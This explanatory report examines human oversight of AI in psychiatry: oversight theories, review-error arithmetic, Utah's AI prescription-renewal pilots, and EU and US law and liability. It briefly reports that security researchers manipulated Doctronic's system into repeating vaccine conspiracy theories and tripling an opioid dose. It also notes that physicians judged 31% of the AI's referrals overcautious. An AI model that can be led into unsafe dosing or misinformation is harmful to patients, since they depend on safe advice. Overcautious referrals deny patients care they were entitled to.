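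The psychiatrist could start by asking the woman with worsening suicidal thoughts what has changed this week, before discussing the score. She could then tell the patient that the hospital's software rated her risk as low and ask what it might have missed. If the patient says that her partner moved out on Sunday and that she has been saving up tablets, the psychiatrist has learned two facts that may not be in the record, and can ask to contact a friend or relative. McCradden and colleagues would want the psychiatrist to accept the patient's distress as real and admit her if there is a bed. If there isn't, the psychiatrist should arrange follow-up calls, review the medication and bring the outpatient appointment forward. Madeira and colleagues would also want the psychiatrist to record why she followed or overrode the score.

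When a patient may have consulted a chatbot, a clinician can mention that many people now use these tools for their mental health and ask whether he has tried one. Kahlon and colleagues suggest asking what he found useful before raising any concerns, and returning to the subject at later visits. If he thinks he has bipolar disorder, the clinician can ask which experiences led him to that idea, then ask about the ones that don't fit.

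All this takes time, and McCradden and colleagues admit that most clinics have little of it. It also can't make up for a system that nobody in the room can correct. A doctor who believed Kathryn could have prescribed the opioids, at some risk of being labelled an overprescriber, but the next pharmacist would still have seen the same score.

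## What makes human oversight meaningful

A misleading score shaped Kathryn's care even though people were involved in every decision. Human oversight is meaningful only if the person supervising can understand, question and change an AI-supported decision, and has the time and authority to do so.

### Approval, monitoring and audit

People can supervise software before, during or after it acts. Approval means nothing happens until a person agrees, as when a psychiatrist signs each prescription a program drafts. With monitoring, the program acts by itself while someone watches and can step in. For example, a nurse might follow an intake assistant's conversations on a screen and take over when a patient mentions suicide. In an audit, someone examines past decisions, usually a sample.

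Approval can stop a mistake before it reaches the patient, but it takes the most staff time, and a doctor who has approved two hundred correct prescriptions in a row may stop reading them. Monitoring fails if a nurse is looking at another conversation when a patient mentions suicide. An audit comes too late to prevent the mistakes it finds, but it can reveal patterns that nobody would notice in single cases. For instance, a psychiatrist using the Ontario ward model on one patient at a time could hardly have discovered that it missed more incidents among Black patients.

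The choice between them depends largely on how quickly a mistake does harm and whether anyone can undo it. If a program wrongly renews an antidepressant, a doctor who finds out a week later can usually phone the patient and correct the error. But if it wrongly rates a suicidal man as safe to go home, he may die before a doctor finds the mistake.

### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argue that people can control a system without approving everything it does. Their *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons, sets two conditions for such control. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of its designers and users and to the relevant facts of the situation. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system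 to understand what it can do and accept that others may hold them responsible for its effects.

A psychiatrist might have fifteen minutes to see a man whom the hospital's software has rated at low risk of suicide. She wants to keep him safe, so it matters a great deal that he lost his job on Monday. If the software uses only old diagnoses and past visits, his score would be the same even had he kept his job, so the software doesn't track her reasons. The psychiatrist and the software together can still meet the condition if she asks what has changed and can act on the answer.

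Tracing can fail even when many people are involved. The psychiatrist's name is on the record, but nobody has told her what the software's score leaves out. The managers who bought the software have never watched anyone use it, and its developer doesn't know that the clinic discharges patients with low scores. The hospital could fix this by appointing a senior clinician who knows the software's weaknesses, decides how staff may use it and answers for that decision.

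### What the reviewer needs

Tracking and tracing apply to the whole arrangement, so they give the psychiatrist little guidance on what she needs during the appointment. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) focus on the reviewer. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a reviewer is effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

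Causal power means the psychiatrist can make a real difference to the system or its effects. She can't recalculate the score, but it may be enough that she can disregard it and arrange for someone to see the man tomorrow. Sterz and colleagues warn against pseudo-options, which only seem to make a difference, like a stop button that doesn't work. If the crisis team accepts only patients with high scores, her freedom to disagree is a pseudo-option.

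Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a response. The clinician needs to know which outcome the score predicts, over what period, from what data, and how often it misses people who later harm themselves, but she doesn't need to understand the algorithm. The hospital could put all this on one page for her to read before the clinic starts. She has to learn about the patient himself by talking to him, and if she spends ten of her fifteen minutes on the record and the notes, she has five left for that.

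Self-control means that an overseer can choose any course open to her and carry it out, which requires attention. A psychiatrist at the end of a night shift may have all the information on her screen but be too tired to take it in. Dull work can also weaken attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles in which so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander.

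A reviewer has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risk while giving other people's interests their due weight. Her intentions may conflict if the clinic judges her by how many patients she discharges. Accountability may make her more careful, but if she has to file a report only when she overrides the software, she may go along with it to avoid the paperwork. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends giving reviewers stimulating work and autonomy, partly because people who find their work meaningful are more likely to want to do it well.

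According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible. A hospital that gives a psychiatrist no time to check a score therefore can't fairly blame her alone when the score is wrong, because she lacked the knowledge that responsibility requires.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power an overseer needs, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool require different kinds of supervision. But a hospital could exploit this vagueness by declaring that an hour's training is enough. A better test of oversight is whether decisions improve when the psychiatrist reviews them.

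### Green's argument against oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green analysed 41 policy documents from around the world. Many of them permit a risky algorithm on condition that a person supervises it. Green argues that the evidence doesn't support this condition, because people often follow wrong outputs and override right ones, and neither training nor explanations reliably fix this. In his view, the policy offers little protection and also does harm, because the promise of a human check reassures the public, helps institutions defend flawed systems and shifts blame to front-line staff.

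A hospital could adopt a suicide-risk model that misses more than half of the patients who later harm themselves, and its managers could answer objections by saying that a psychiatrist always makes the final decision. That is a safeguard only if somebody has tested whether psychiatrists notice the patients the model misses. Green wants institutions to produce this kind of evidence before they adopt a system, and to justify using the algorithm at all.

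Sterz and colleagues accept much of this criticism, and add that developers often build AI to outperform the experts who must supervise it. But they point to cases in which operators caught automated errors, and to new ways of dividing the work. In one of these, called conformal prediction, the software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the software uses it; otherwise a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, people and software together were more accurate when people could choose only from the set. This would be hard for psychiatric diagnosis, because the guarantee depends on a large collection of past cases with known correct answers.

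Defenders of oversight can also reply that poor supervision may be better than none, especially when the software is weak. Green could agree, since the proposal is to test supervision, not abolish it. Human review also has purposes besides accuracy. A patient who disputes a diagnosis needs someone who will listen and can change the record, even if that person is no better than the software at diagnosis. That is a good reason to keep a person involved, but it doesn't justify a hospital's claim that the person makes the software safe.

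### When review reduces errors

Some arithmetic shows what a reviewer has to achieve. Let *e* be the share of the software's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes to something wrong. The errors that remain after review are those the reviewer missed and those the reviewer introduced:

final error = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

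Without review, the error rate is *e*. Review reduces it only if the reviewer corrects more outputs than they spoil:

*ed* > (1 − *e*)*f*

The table applies this to 1,000 outputs from software that is wrong 5% of the time. Both reviewers correct 40% of the errors, but one wrongly changes 5% of the correct outputs and the other 1%.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Reviewer who spoils 5% | Reviewer who spoils 1% |
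|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 50 | 50 |
| Errors corrected | 20 | 20 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 47.5 | 9.5 |
| Errors after review | 77.5 (7.75%) | 39.5 (3.95%) |

If software is wrong 5% of the time, a psychiatrist who catches 40% of its errors but wrongly changes 5% of its correct outputs makes the results worse. Correct outputs are 19 times as common as errors, so to improve accuracy she has to be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong output as a right one, and she is only eight times as likely. The break-even ratio would be 4 if the software were wrong 20% of the time, and 99 if it were wrong 1% of the time. Review therefore becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone as software improves. A reviewer can't easily solve this by becoming more suspicious, because she would tend to change more correct outputs as well as more wrong ones.

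The formula counts all errors equally, which is often unreasonable in psychiatry. The software might rate as safe 50 patients who are in danger, and the reviewer might correct 20 of these ratings while arranging 47.5 unnecessary follow-up calls. She has increased the number of errors, but few people would want her to stop. If missing a patient in danger is *c* times as bad as an unnecessary call, review is worthwhile when *c* × *ed* exceeds (1 − *e*)*f*, which here requires *c* to be above about 2.4. This argument works only if she catches the dangerous errors and the ones she introduces are mild. If she often sends home patients whom the software had correctly flagged, the same weighting counts against review.

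### Why clinics rarely know whether review helps

A clinic can measure *d* and *f* only if it knows which of the program's outputs were wrong. Psychiatrists often disagree about diagnoses, so when one changes an output, a colleague may not be able to tell whether the change was correct.

Risk scores are even harder to check. One patient's suicide attempt doesn't prove that a score of 3% was wrong, and the reviewer's decision may also change the outcome. If she keeps a low-scoring man in hospital and he survives, nobody can know whether he would have died at home. With antidepressants, the clinic sees how the patient did on the drug he took, but not how he would have done on the one the reviewer rejected.

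A clinic can still measure part of the problem. It can plant errors in test cases and count how many staff find, although planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. It can ask a panel of psychiatrists to judge a sample of cases without seeing the software's output. It can also count how often reviewers catch clear factual errors, such as a wrong dose in a summary or a pregnancy the software overlooked.

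The override rate is a very weak measure of the quality of oversight, though many services will be tempted to use it because the software can log overrides automatically. If 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and a psychiatrist overrides 50, she may have corrected every error. She may also have changed 50 correct outputs and missed all the wrong ones, which doubles the error rate to 10%. A low override rate may mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is reading its output. Setting a target for overrides would only encourage staff to reach that number, whether or not their overrides were correct.

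### Recorded reasons

Clinics can seldom check whether the reviewer was right, but they might at least check how she reasoned. Madeira and colleagues propose replacing the symbolic "human-in-the-loop" with a standard called "human-in-reasoning". Under this standard, the clinician must understand what the output is for and where it is unreliable, test it against the patient and the circumstances, and record why she followed or departed from it. They want institutions to require this for high-stakes decisions, especially about admission, discharge, compulsory care and suicide risk. The software must also give reasons clinicians can understand, show how certain its output is, and warn when a patient differs from the people in its data.

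For the man who lost his job, a note reading "score reviewed, agree" would not meet the standard. A better note might read: "Low score uses records up to June. Lost job Monday, has started giving away his tools. Not relying on score. Crisis team tomorrow." If the clinician follows the score, she also has to explain why. She might write that he is sleeping well, that his brother is staying with him, and that he denied suicidal thoughts when she asked directly.

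Requiring clinicians to give reasons whether they agree or disagree with the software removes one incentive to defer to it, because agreeing no longer means less paperwork. It also lets an auditor check whether the notes mention facts about the patient or repeat the same sentence from case to case. The patient can read the reasons too, and if they cite his giving away his tools as a sign of risk, he can explain that he was moving to a flat.

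Clinicians may write their notes to protect themselves from lawsuits. Madeira and colleagues cite a survey of 254 Italian psychiatrists, most of whom reported practising defensively because they feared liability. A worried psychiatrist could learn to write a paragraph justifying whatever she already planned to do. Good reasons can also lead to a bad decision, so the notes can't replace measurements of *d* and *f* where those are possible. Writing the notes also takes time from a fifteen-minute appointment. Madeira and colleagues present their standard as a proposal and list the documentation burden among the effects that researchers still need to study. Limiting the standard to a few serious decisions seems essential, since a psychiatrist who had to justify every automated reminder would soon be pasting in stock phrases.

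### Utah's agreement with Legion Health

Utah plans to move from approval to audit in stages. In March 2026 the state signed a 12-month agreement under which an AI system from Legion Health, a virtual psychiatric clinic, may renew some psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which runs the programme, calls this "regulatory mitigation". The state suspends enforcement of certain licensing rules to collect evidence before deciding whether to change them. It doesn't endorse the product.

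The agreement covers only drugs that a clinician has already prescribed, at the same dose. Hart's *Chatbots are now prescribing psychiatric drugs* (The Verge) reports that it covers 15 drugs, including fluoxetine, sertraline, bupropion and mirtazapine. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026), it excludes controlled substances, benzodiazepines, antipsychotics, lithium, valproate and anything that needs new blood tests or heart monitoring to be renewed safely.

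Patients must be stable. Hart reports that they are ineligible if their drug or dose changed recently or if they had a psychiatric hospital stay in the past year. Patients opt in, prove who they are and show that they have a prescription, for instance with a photograph of the bottle. The chatbot then asks about symptoms, side effects, suicidal thoughts and pregnancy. Patients must see a healthcare provider after ten refills or six months, whichever comes first.

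The AI must pass a case to a clinician if it finds signs of suicidality, mania, pregnancy, severe side effects or worsening symptoms, or if the patient asks for a person. The state describes this escalation as immediate, but TechRepublic reports that urgent reviews may take up to 24 business hours to reach a provider's queue. If that means three eight-hour working days, it is far too long for someone who has just reported suicidal thoughts.

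Human review becomes lighter as the pilot proceeds:

| Stage | Human review | Agreement needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 requests | Physician reviews each one before it goes to the pharmacy | Above 98% |
| Next 1,000 requests | Physician reviews each one afterwards | Above 99% |
| Later requests | Monthly random sample, about 5 to 10% according to Hart | – |

Legion has to report monthly on renewals accepted and denied, its rate of agreement with physicians, complaints, and harm to patients. The state can end the agreement at any time, and the office commits in its *Frequently Asked Questions* to checking the key figures itself.

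### Whether the Utah safeguards are meaningful

Restricting which drugs the AI can renew makes later review more defensible. A physician who discovers a week later that the AI should not have renewed sertraline can usually still act in time. The same delay could be dangerous with lithium, which can poison a patient if its level in the blood rises.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition is less clearly met. The office requires every prescription to carry the name of a licensed physician, who approves it directly or through a protocol physicians have set for the AI. Once direct approval ends, a physician's name may appear on a renewal that no physician has seen. This can still meet the condition if the physician understands the system, helped to write the protocol and can change or stop it. If the company only uses the physician's licence number, the physician can be blamed for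 the renewal but does not control the system.

The reviewers' motives also matter, because each company employs the physician whose name is on its refills, and Legion can reduce human review only if physicians agree with its AI. The state's acne pilot, in which AI writes new prescriptions for creams and gels, is better arranged because a physician chosen by the medical licensing board oversees the reviews, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

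The agreement thresholds have three weaknesses. One is that careless review would move the pilot forward fastest, because a physician who approves everything without reading it produces 100% agreement.

High agreement is also easy to reach when nearly every patient should get the refill. If 1% of requests came from patients who needed a clinician, software that renewed every prescription would be wrong on about two or three of the first 250 requests. The threshold allows four disagreements, so this software would probably pass even with perfect reviewers. Utah could prevent this by separately testing how often the AI misses a reason to escalate. For pilots in which AI starts new treatments, the office already requires "zero missed hard stops" as well as 95% agreement.

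Finally, physicians may disagree with each other. In the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*, Utah asks companies to compare how often the AI disagrees with physicians to a measured rate of disagreement between physicians. This requirement is useful because it can expose reviewers who defer to the software. If physicians judged independently, even an AI that always gave the majority's answer would disagree with a single physician at least half as often as two physicians disagree with each other. Legion's AI therefore can't be expected to stay under 2% disagreement with independent reviewers unless two physicians would disagree on fewer than 4% of requests. If two physicians would disagree on 10% and the AI still reaches 98% agreement, the reviewers are probably following it. To find out, Legion would need a second physician to judge at least a sample of requests without seeing the AI's answer.

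### The access argument and its critics

Utah's main argument for the pilot is access to care. The office states that most of the state's counties have a shortage of mental health providers, leaving up to 500,000 residents without adequate access. Automated renewals would get medication to stable patients faster and more cheaply, and give clinicians more time for complicated cases.

Brent Kious, a psychiatrist at the University of Utah, told Hart that the tool probably won't increase access for those who need care most, because its users must already have a prescription. Kious said most psychiatrists will renew a prescription for free and without an appointment unless they are worried about the patient or the drug is risky, and the AI has to leave those cases to clinicians. Legion plans to charge $19 a month.

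This is a strong reply to the claim about the 500,000, which measures the shortage and not the number of people the pilot could help. The pilot could still help patients whose doctors retire, move or take a week to answer messages, since stopping an antidepressant suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms. Clinicians will gain little time while a physician has to check every request, and nobody yet knows whether they would use any time saved later to see new patients. Legion could report how many users had recently run out of medication, which would test the access argument much better than a count of renewals.

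Kious and John Torous also worry that automatic renewal will keep people on drugs they no longer need. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, this is a failure of tracking. A good psychiatrist sometimes sees that a patient has been well for a year and suggests reducing the dose. The AI can only renew the prescription or refer the patient, so a patient who is doing well may be classed as the ideal candidate for another refill. The required visit every six months offers some protection, provided the clinician uses it to ask whether the patient still wants the drug.

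Kious also worries that patients may change their answers until the chatbot approves the refill. Patients can mislead a psychiatrist too, but a psychiatrist notices how they look and what they avoid saying. Legion's president, Arthur MacWaters, replied that the process never relies on a single answer from the patient, and cited the limits on drugs and patients, the safety screens and the role of pharmacists. Recording repeated attempts and showing them to the reviewing physician would answer the objection more directly.

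### Results so far

Legion has no results. The pilot was due to start in April 2026, but Constantin reports that the company now plans to launch it by the end of the year.

The nearest evidence comes from Doctronic's pilot, which covers nearly 200 drugs, most of them not psychiatric. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives figures for the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They judged 31% of the referrals overcautious.

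If wanting more information counts as disagreement, Doctronic's 91% is well below the 98% Legion must reach. Legion's task should be easier, because its list leaves out drugs that need new laboratory tests. The 91% also doesn't measure how often either side was right. The physicians judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed a symptom it never asked about.

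After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Physicians were still authorising every prescription at that stage, so this result reflects the AI and its reviewers together. The office also acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefit. Security researchers had got Doctronic's system to repeat vaccine conspiracy theories and triple an opioid dose. The office considers harm to typical users unlikely, and the pilot can't dispense opioids.

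Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the Doctronic agreement only after the state had signed it, and in April 2026 asked for a suspension. It argued that a renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, including checks for side effects and new drug interactions. The state refused, pointing out that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation. That was a fair answer for the first phase, but it does not justify the later ones. The health law scholar Michelle Mello has warned of "scope creep", in which a company expands an approved system with less scrutiny than it initially faced. Legion Health describes "fully autonomous care" as its third phase.

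Even if none of the first 1,250 patients at Legion came to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about one in 400, by the usual 95% confidence calculation. At that rate, 100,000 renewals a year would seriously harm about 250 people, and a monthly sample of 5 to 10% would include only a small share of their cases.

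## What the law requires and who is responsible for harm

Utah suspended some licensing rules so that software could renew psychiatric prescriptions with less and less human review. Most other lawmakers who have dealt with AI in mental health care have insisted on a human role, but they disagree about what it should be. The European Union requires companies to build high-risk systems so that a person can supervise them. Nevada bars AI from almost all clinical work. Colorado lets AI draft a treatment plan if a clinician approves it. From January 2027, California will require clinics to protect clinicians' ability to use their own judgment. If a patient dies, a court must still decide who was at fault, mostly under older law.

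### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

For systems that the AI Act (2024) classes as high-risk, Article 14 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand what it can and can't do, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, deployers, such as hospitals, must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

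These articles cover much of what effective oversight needs but don't set a standard for how well it has to work. A hospital could comply by training its psychiatrists and letting them override the software, even if they never caught a mistake. The articles also don't specify how much time a reviewer should have, although a regulator could argue that "support" includes enough time to check a score.

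When psychiatric software is high-risk under the EU's AI Act, it is usually because it is a medical device. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires an outside body to assess most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, and the AI Act treats devices that need this assessment as high-risk. A program that ranks antidepressants would probably be high-risk, while a scribe that only drafts notes probably wouldn't. Madeira and colleagues point out that such scribes can still distort later care by dropping a qualification or overstating a diagnosis. The AI Act separately lists emergency triage systems as high-risk.

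The Act originally set the requirements to start in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for medical devices. In its Digital Omnibus of November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Madeira and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still give August 2026 as the main date for high-risk systems but warn that the timetable may change. On either timetable, Article 14 does not yet bind the makers of software that is high-risk because it is a medical device. It may never bind them directly, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk requirements don't apply automatically.

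### Automated scoring under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents, but they come with safeguards such as the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision. The rules are stricter for health data.

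The EU Court of Justice's ruling in *SCHUFA* (2023) made it harder to argue that a psychiatrist's signature takes a decision outside Article 22. The case was about a German credit agency that calculated how likely people were to repay loans, while the bank decided whether to lend. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could have avoided Article 22 by pointing to the bank, which couldn't explain the score.

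If a crisis team accepts only patients with high scores, the same reasoning suggests that the score counts as the decision, even if a nurse enters the result. A score that only prompts a psychiatrist to ask more questions would fall outside Article 22. This is an inference from a case about loans. A hospital could reply that its staff can examine the patient, whereas the bank had little besides the score.

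In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. If a company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh that claim against her right. Such a right would have given Kathryn, whose opioid score came from a formula that its maker kept secret, a much better chance of correcting her record.

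### Decision support that avoids FDA review

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act (2016), decision-support software is not regulated as a device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a recording of brain waves. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or treatment guidelines. It must give its recommendations to a health professional, not a patient. It must also let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

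A program that lists several antidepressants and shows the evidence for each could meet these conditions. One that displays a single drug without explanation would fail the fourth, and one that infers depression from the sound of a patient's voice would probably fail the first. Suicide alerts may also fail to qualify, because the FDA assumes that clinicians making urgent decisions don't have time to review the basis of the advice. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its policy on software that gives a single recommendation, provided only one option is clinically appropriate. This change will seldom help a tool for depression, since several drugs are usually reasonable.

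The fourth condition requires only that the software let clinicians review the evidence, so a program can meet it even if they never do. Reviewing the evidence also may not prevent poor decisions. In the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians who saw the features behind a wrong recommendation still chose worse drugs than clinicians who received no advice.

The National Law Review's *Today's Goldilocks Problem* (2026) reports that the FDA has authorised more than 1,900 digital health devices, but that many AI companies try to present their products as general wellness tools or exempt decision support. A psychiatrist therefore can't assume that the FDA has checked whether a program's recommendations are sound.

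### State limits on clinicians

Several states regulate how clinicians may use AI. Much of this legislation is about therapy, so it takes a close reading to tell whether it applies to a psychiatrist choosing a drug.

| State | AI's permitted part in treatment decisions | Are prescribing psychiatrists covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada | None; administrative support only | Yes, by name |
| Illinois | May draft recommendations and plans if the clinician reviews and approves them; may not detect emotions or mental states | No, but psychiatric nurses are |
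| Rhode Island | May not "determine" recommendations or treatment plans | Apparently |
| Colorado | May draft recommendations and plans if the clinician reviews and approves them | Unclear if they don't offer therapy |

The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) bars psychiatrists and other listed professionals from using AI "in connection with providing professional mental and behavioral health care directly to a patient". It makes an exception for administrative tasks such as scheduling, billing and organising session notes, but clinicians must check the notes themselves. Since "care" includes diagnosis and treatment, a psychiatrist who asks an LLM to rank antidepressants for a patient probably breaks this law. The exception for billing suggests that the ban covers even AI the patient never interacts with, although "directly to a patient" could be read more narrowly. The law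 does not list family doctors, so a family doctor could use the same LLM for the same patient.

Illinois has the opposite gap. The *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* defines therapy broadly enough to include diagnosing and treating mental illness, but its definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians. A psychiatric nurse who prescribes sertraline must therefore review and approve an AI recommendation, while a psychiatrist is exempt from that rule. The Act's ban on using AI to detect emotions or mental states has no exception for output that a clinician has checked. The ban clearly covers software that detects sadness from a person's face, but it is less clear whether it covers a program that proposes a diagnosis of depression from a written history.

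The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (2026) does not exclude physicians. The law firm Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) reads it as covering psychiatrists. How the act applies to them depends largely on the word "determine". If a program suggests three drugs and the psychiatrist picks one after talking to the patient, she could reasonably say she determined the treatment. The act exempts tools that the FDA has cleared, so a company that designs its software to avoid FDA review gives up this exemption.

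Colorado's rules took effect on 12 August 2026, according to Digital Health Insights (2026). They apply to people "lawfully permitted to provide psychotherapy services" (Colorado General Assembly), which could include psychiatrists who offer therapy. The rules allow AI to take part in therapeutic communication only while the clinician is also taking part in real time, according to the official summary of the Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026). Maine allows AI recommendations that a clinician reviews and approves, according to The National Law Review.

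Approval rules achieve little if clinicians approve plans without reading them. Nevada's near-ban avoids that problem, but it would probably keep psychiatrists from using a tool like PETRUSHKA, which helped patients stay on their antidepressants. It makes little sense to treat a tested tool that ranks treatments for the psychiatrist and patient to discuss like an untested chatbot that chooses the treatment.

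### California's veto and its new law

California's legislature tried to require approval for a wider range of tasks. The final version of SB 903 would have prohibited AI from making therapeutic decisions or detecting mental states without a licensed professional's review and approval, according to CalMatters' *SB 903* (2026). The bill would also have required consent before AI screened a patient for care. The Assembly passed it 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. He objected that it would limit clinicians' use of tools, including by "requiring routine screening determinations to receive direct approval".

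TechNet, a technology trade group, had made the same complaint in the Los Angeles Times' *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice* (2026), saying that the bill put a "clinician bottleneck" in front of tools that help patients reach care faster. Associations of hospitals and doctors also objected. In a joint letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026), they argued that screening tools support clinicians' judgement and direct patients to the right care.

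The National Union of Healthcare Workers, a co-sponsor, thinks clinicians are most needed in screening. It has complained to state regulators about an online tool at Kaiser Permanente that asks patients about anxiety or depression and recommends care before a professional could have read the answers. Kaiser says the tool doesn't use AI to diagnose patients or make clinical decisions.

Whether a screening decision is routine depends on what happens next. If software books an unnecessary appointment, the clinician will find out when they meet the patient, but if it sends a suicidal woman to a self-help course, no clinician may ever see her. A narrower bill could require approval only when software recommends less care or a longer wait, so software could still speed up access for everyone else. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 903, plans to reintroduce it in the session that opens on 7 December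 2026.

On the day of the veto, Newsom signed AB 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to health care generally, including psychiatrists' offices. Legislators weakened its main rule as the bill progressed. In April, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026), the bill would have banned AI from any task that replaced a professional's judgement. By May, according to the board, it would have barred clinical decisions based solely on the output of decision support. As signed, the law requires clinics to take reasonable steps to ensure that a professional "retains the ability" to exercise independent judgement, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*.

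A psychiatrist who approves every output without reading it still has that ability, but the rule should stop a clinic from making its software's recommendations binding. AB 1979 also bars AI from independently performing clinical functions that require a licence, so the later stages of a pilot like Utah's would probably be illegal in California. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) explains that physicians who break the law fall under their licensing board's jurisdiction.

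A companion law, SB 503, takes effect on the same day. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) reports that the law requires developers and clinics to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce foreseeable bias in decision support. Developers will have to tell clinics whom their training data represent and how they tested for bias. That could help a hospital discover that a model is biased before buying it.

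### One death after a low score and one after a high score

Complying with these rules doesn't protect a psychiatrist from a negligence claim. The patient's family generally has to show that she owed him a duty of care, that she fell below the standard of a reasonably competent psychiatrist, and that this failure caused his death.

Suppose the hospital's software gives a man a low risk score, his psychiatrist sends him home, and he kills himself that week. His death doesn't prove she was negligent, because some patients rated low risk do kill themselves. The court would ask what a competent psychiatrist would have done. If she asked about suicidal thoughts, learned that his brother was staying with him and arranged a call for the next day, she may well have met the standard. If she skipped the questions because the score was low, the score would be a weak defence, since competent psychiatrists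 don't judge suicide risk from a record alone. In England she would also have to explain why she ignored national guidance against using such tools to decide who gets treatment.

Even if a clinician was careless, the family of a patient who died may lose their case because they can't prove causation. Many courts require them to show that the patient would probably have survived with proper care. They can't show that if proper care would have prevented only 40% of such deaths, although some courts award damages for a lost chance of survival.

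Suppose the software gives the man a high score. The psychiatrist talks to him, decides he is safe at home with a call the next day, and he dies. The legal test is the same, but the record now contains a warning that she rejected. A 2025 experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues suggests how a jury might react. Mock jurors read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI system had detected the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. Jurors were more lenient toward the radiologist when they learned how often the AI raised false alarms.

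The psychiatrist's lawyer should therefore explain what the score meant. If 4% of flagged patients attempt suicide, 96% do not, so sending a flagged patient home isn't careless in itself. Her decision would be hard to defend if she had dismissed the alert without speaking to the patient. Her best evidence would be a note of her reasons, written at the time.

She could have avoided this claim by detaining him. A patient she detains unnecessarily may be badly harmed, but he is alive, and he would find it hard to prove that he would have been safe at home. A psychiatrist who fears being sued therefore has a reason to act on high scores even when she disagrees with them. Madeira and colleagues warn that risk scores "should not become warrants for restriction".

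### Claims against the developer

The family might instead sue the company that made the software. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024) makes this easier for products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and imposes strict liability, so the family must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the company was careless. It also covers medically recognised psychological harm, which a patient who survives could claim for.

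Proving a defect in opaque software is hard for an outsider. If the family presents enough facts to make its claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court may presume a defect if the company doesn't comply, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. It may also presume causation if the defect typically leads to the kind of damage the family claims. The company can try to rebut these presumptions.

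In the first case, the family would have a good claim if an update had stopped the software from reading emergency department records, so that it missed an overdose the man had taken a month earlier. Their claim would be weak if the software had worked as intended, because a single death doesn't show that a low score was defective.

The directive also doesn't cover a hospital that uses sound software badly, for instance by discharging everyone with a low score. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped with claims over such misuse, which depend on fault. Courts could have presumed that a hospital's breach of a relevant duty caused the AI's output if the breach had probably influenced it. The European Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its 2025 work programme because it foresaw no agreement. Families still have to rely on negligence law, which varies by country.

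### Justified integration and layered accountability

Madeira and colleagues propose a standard of care for psychiatrists who use AI, which they call justified integration. A psychiatrist should have good reasons for following or rejecting an output. As under their human-in-reasoning standard, she has to know the tool's limits, check its output against the patient and record her reasons in high-stakes decisions. She should also consider whether her patient resembles the people in the tool's data, and tell the patient about the AI when it matters to their consent or trust.

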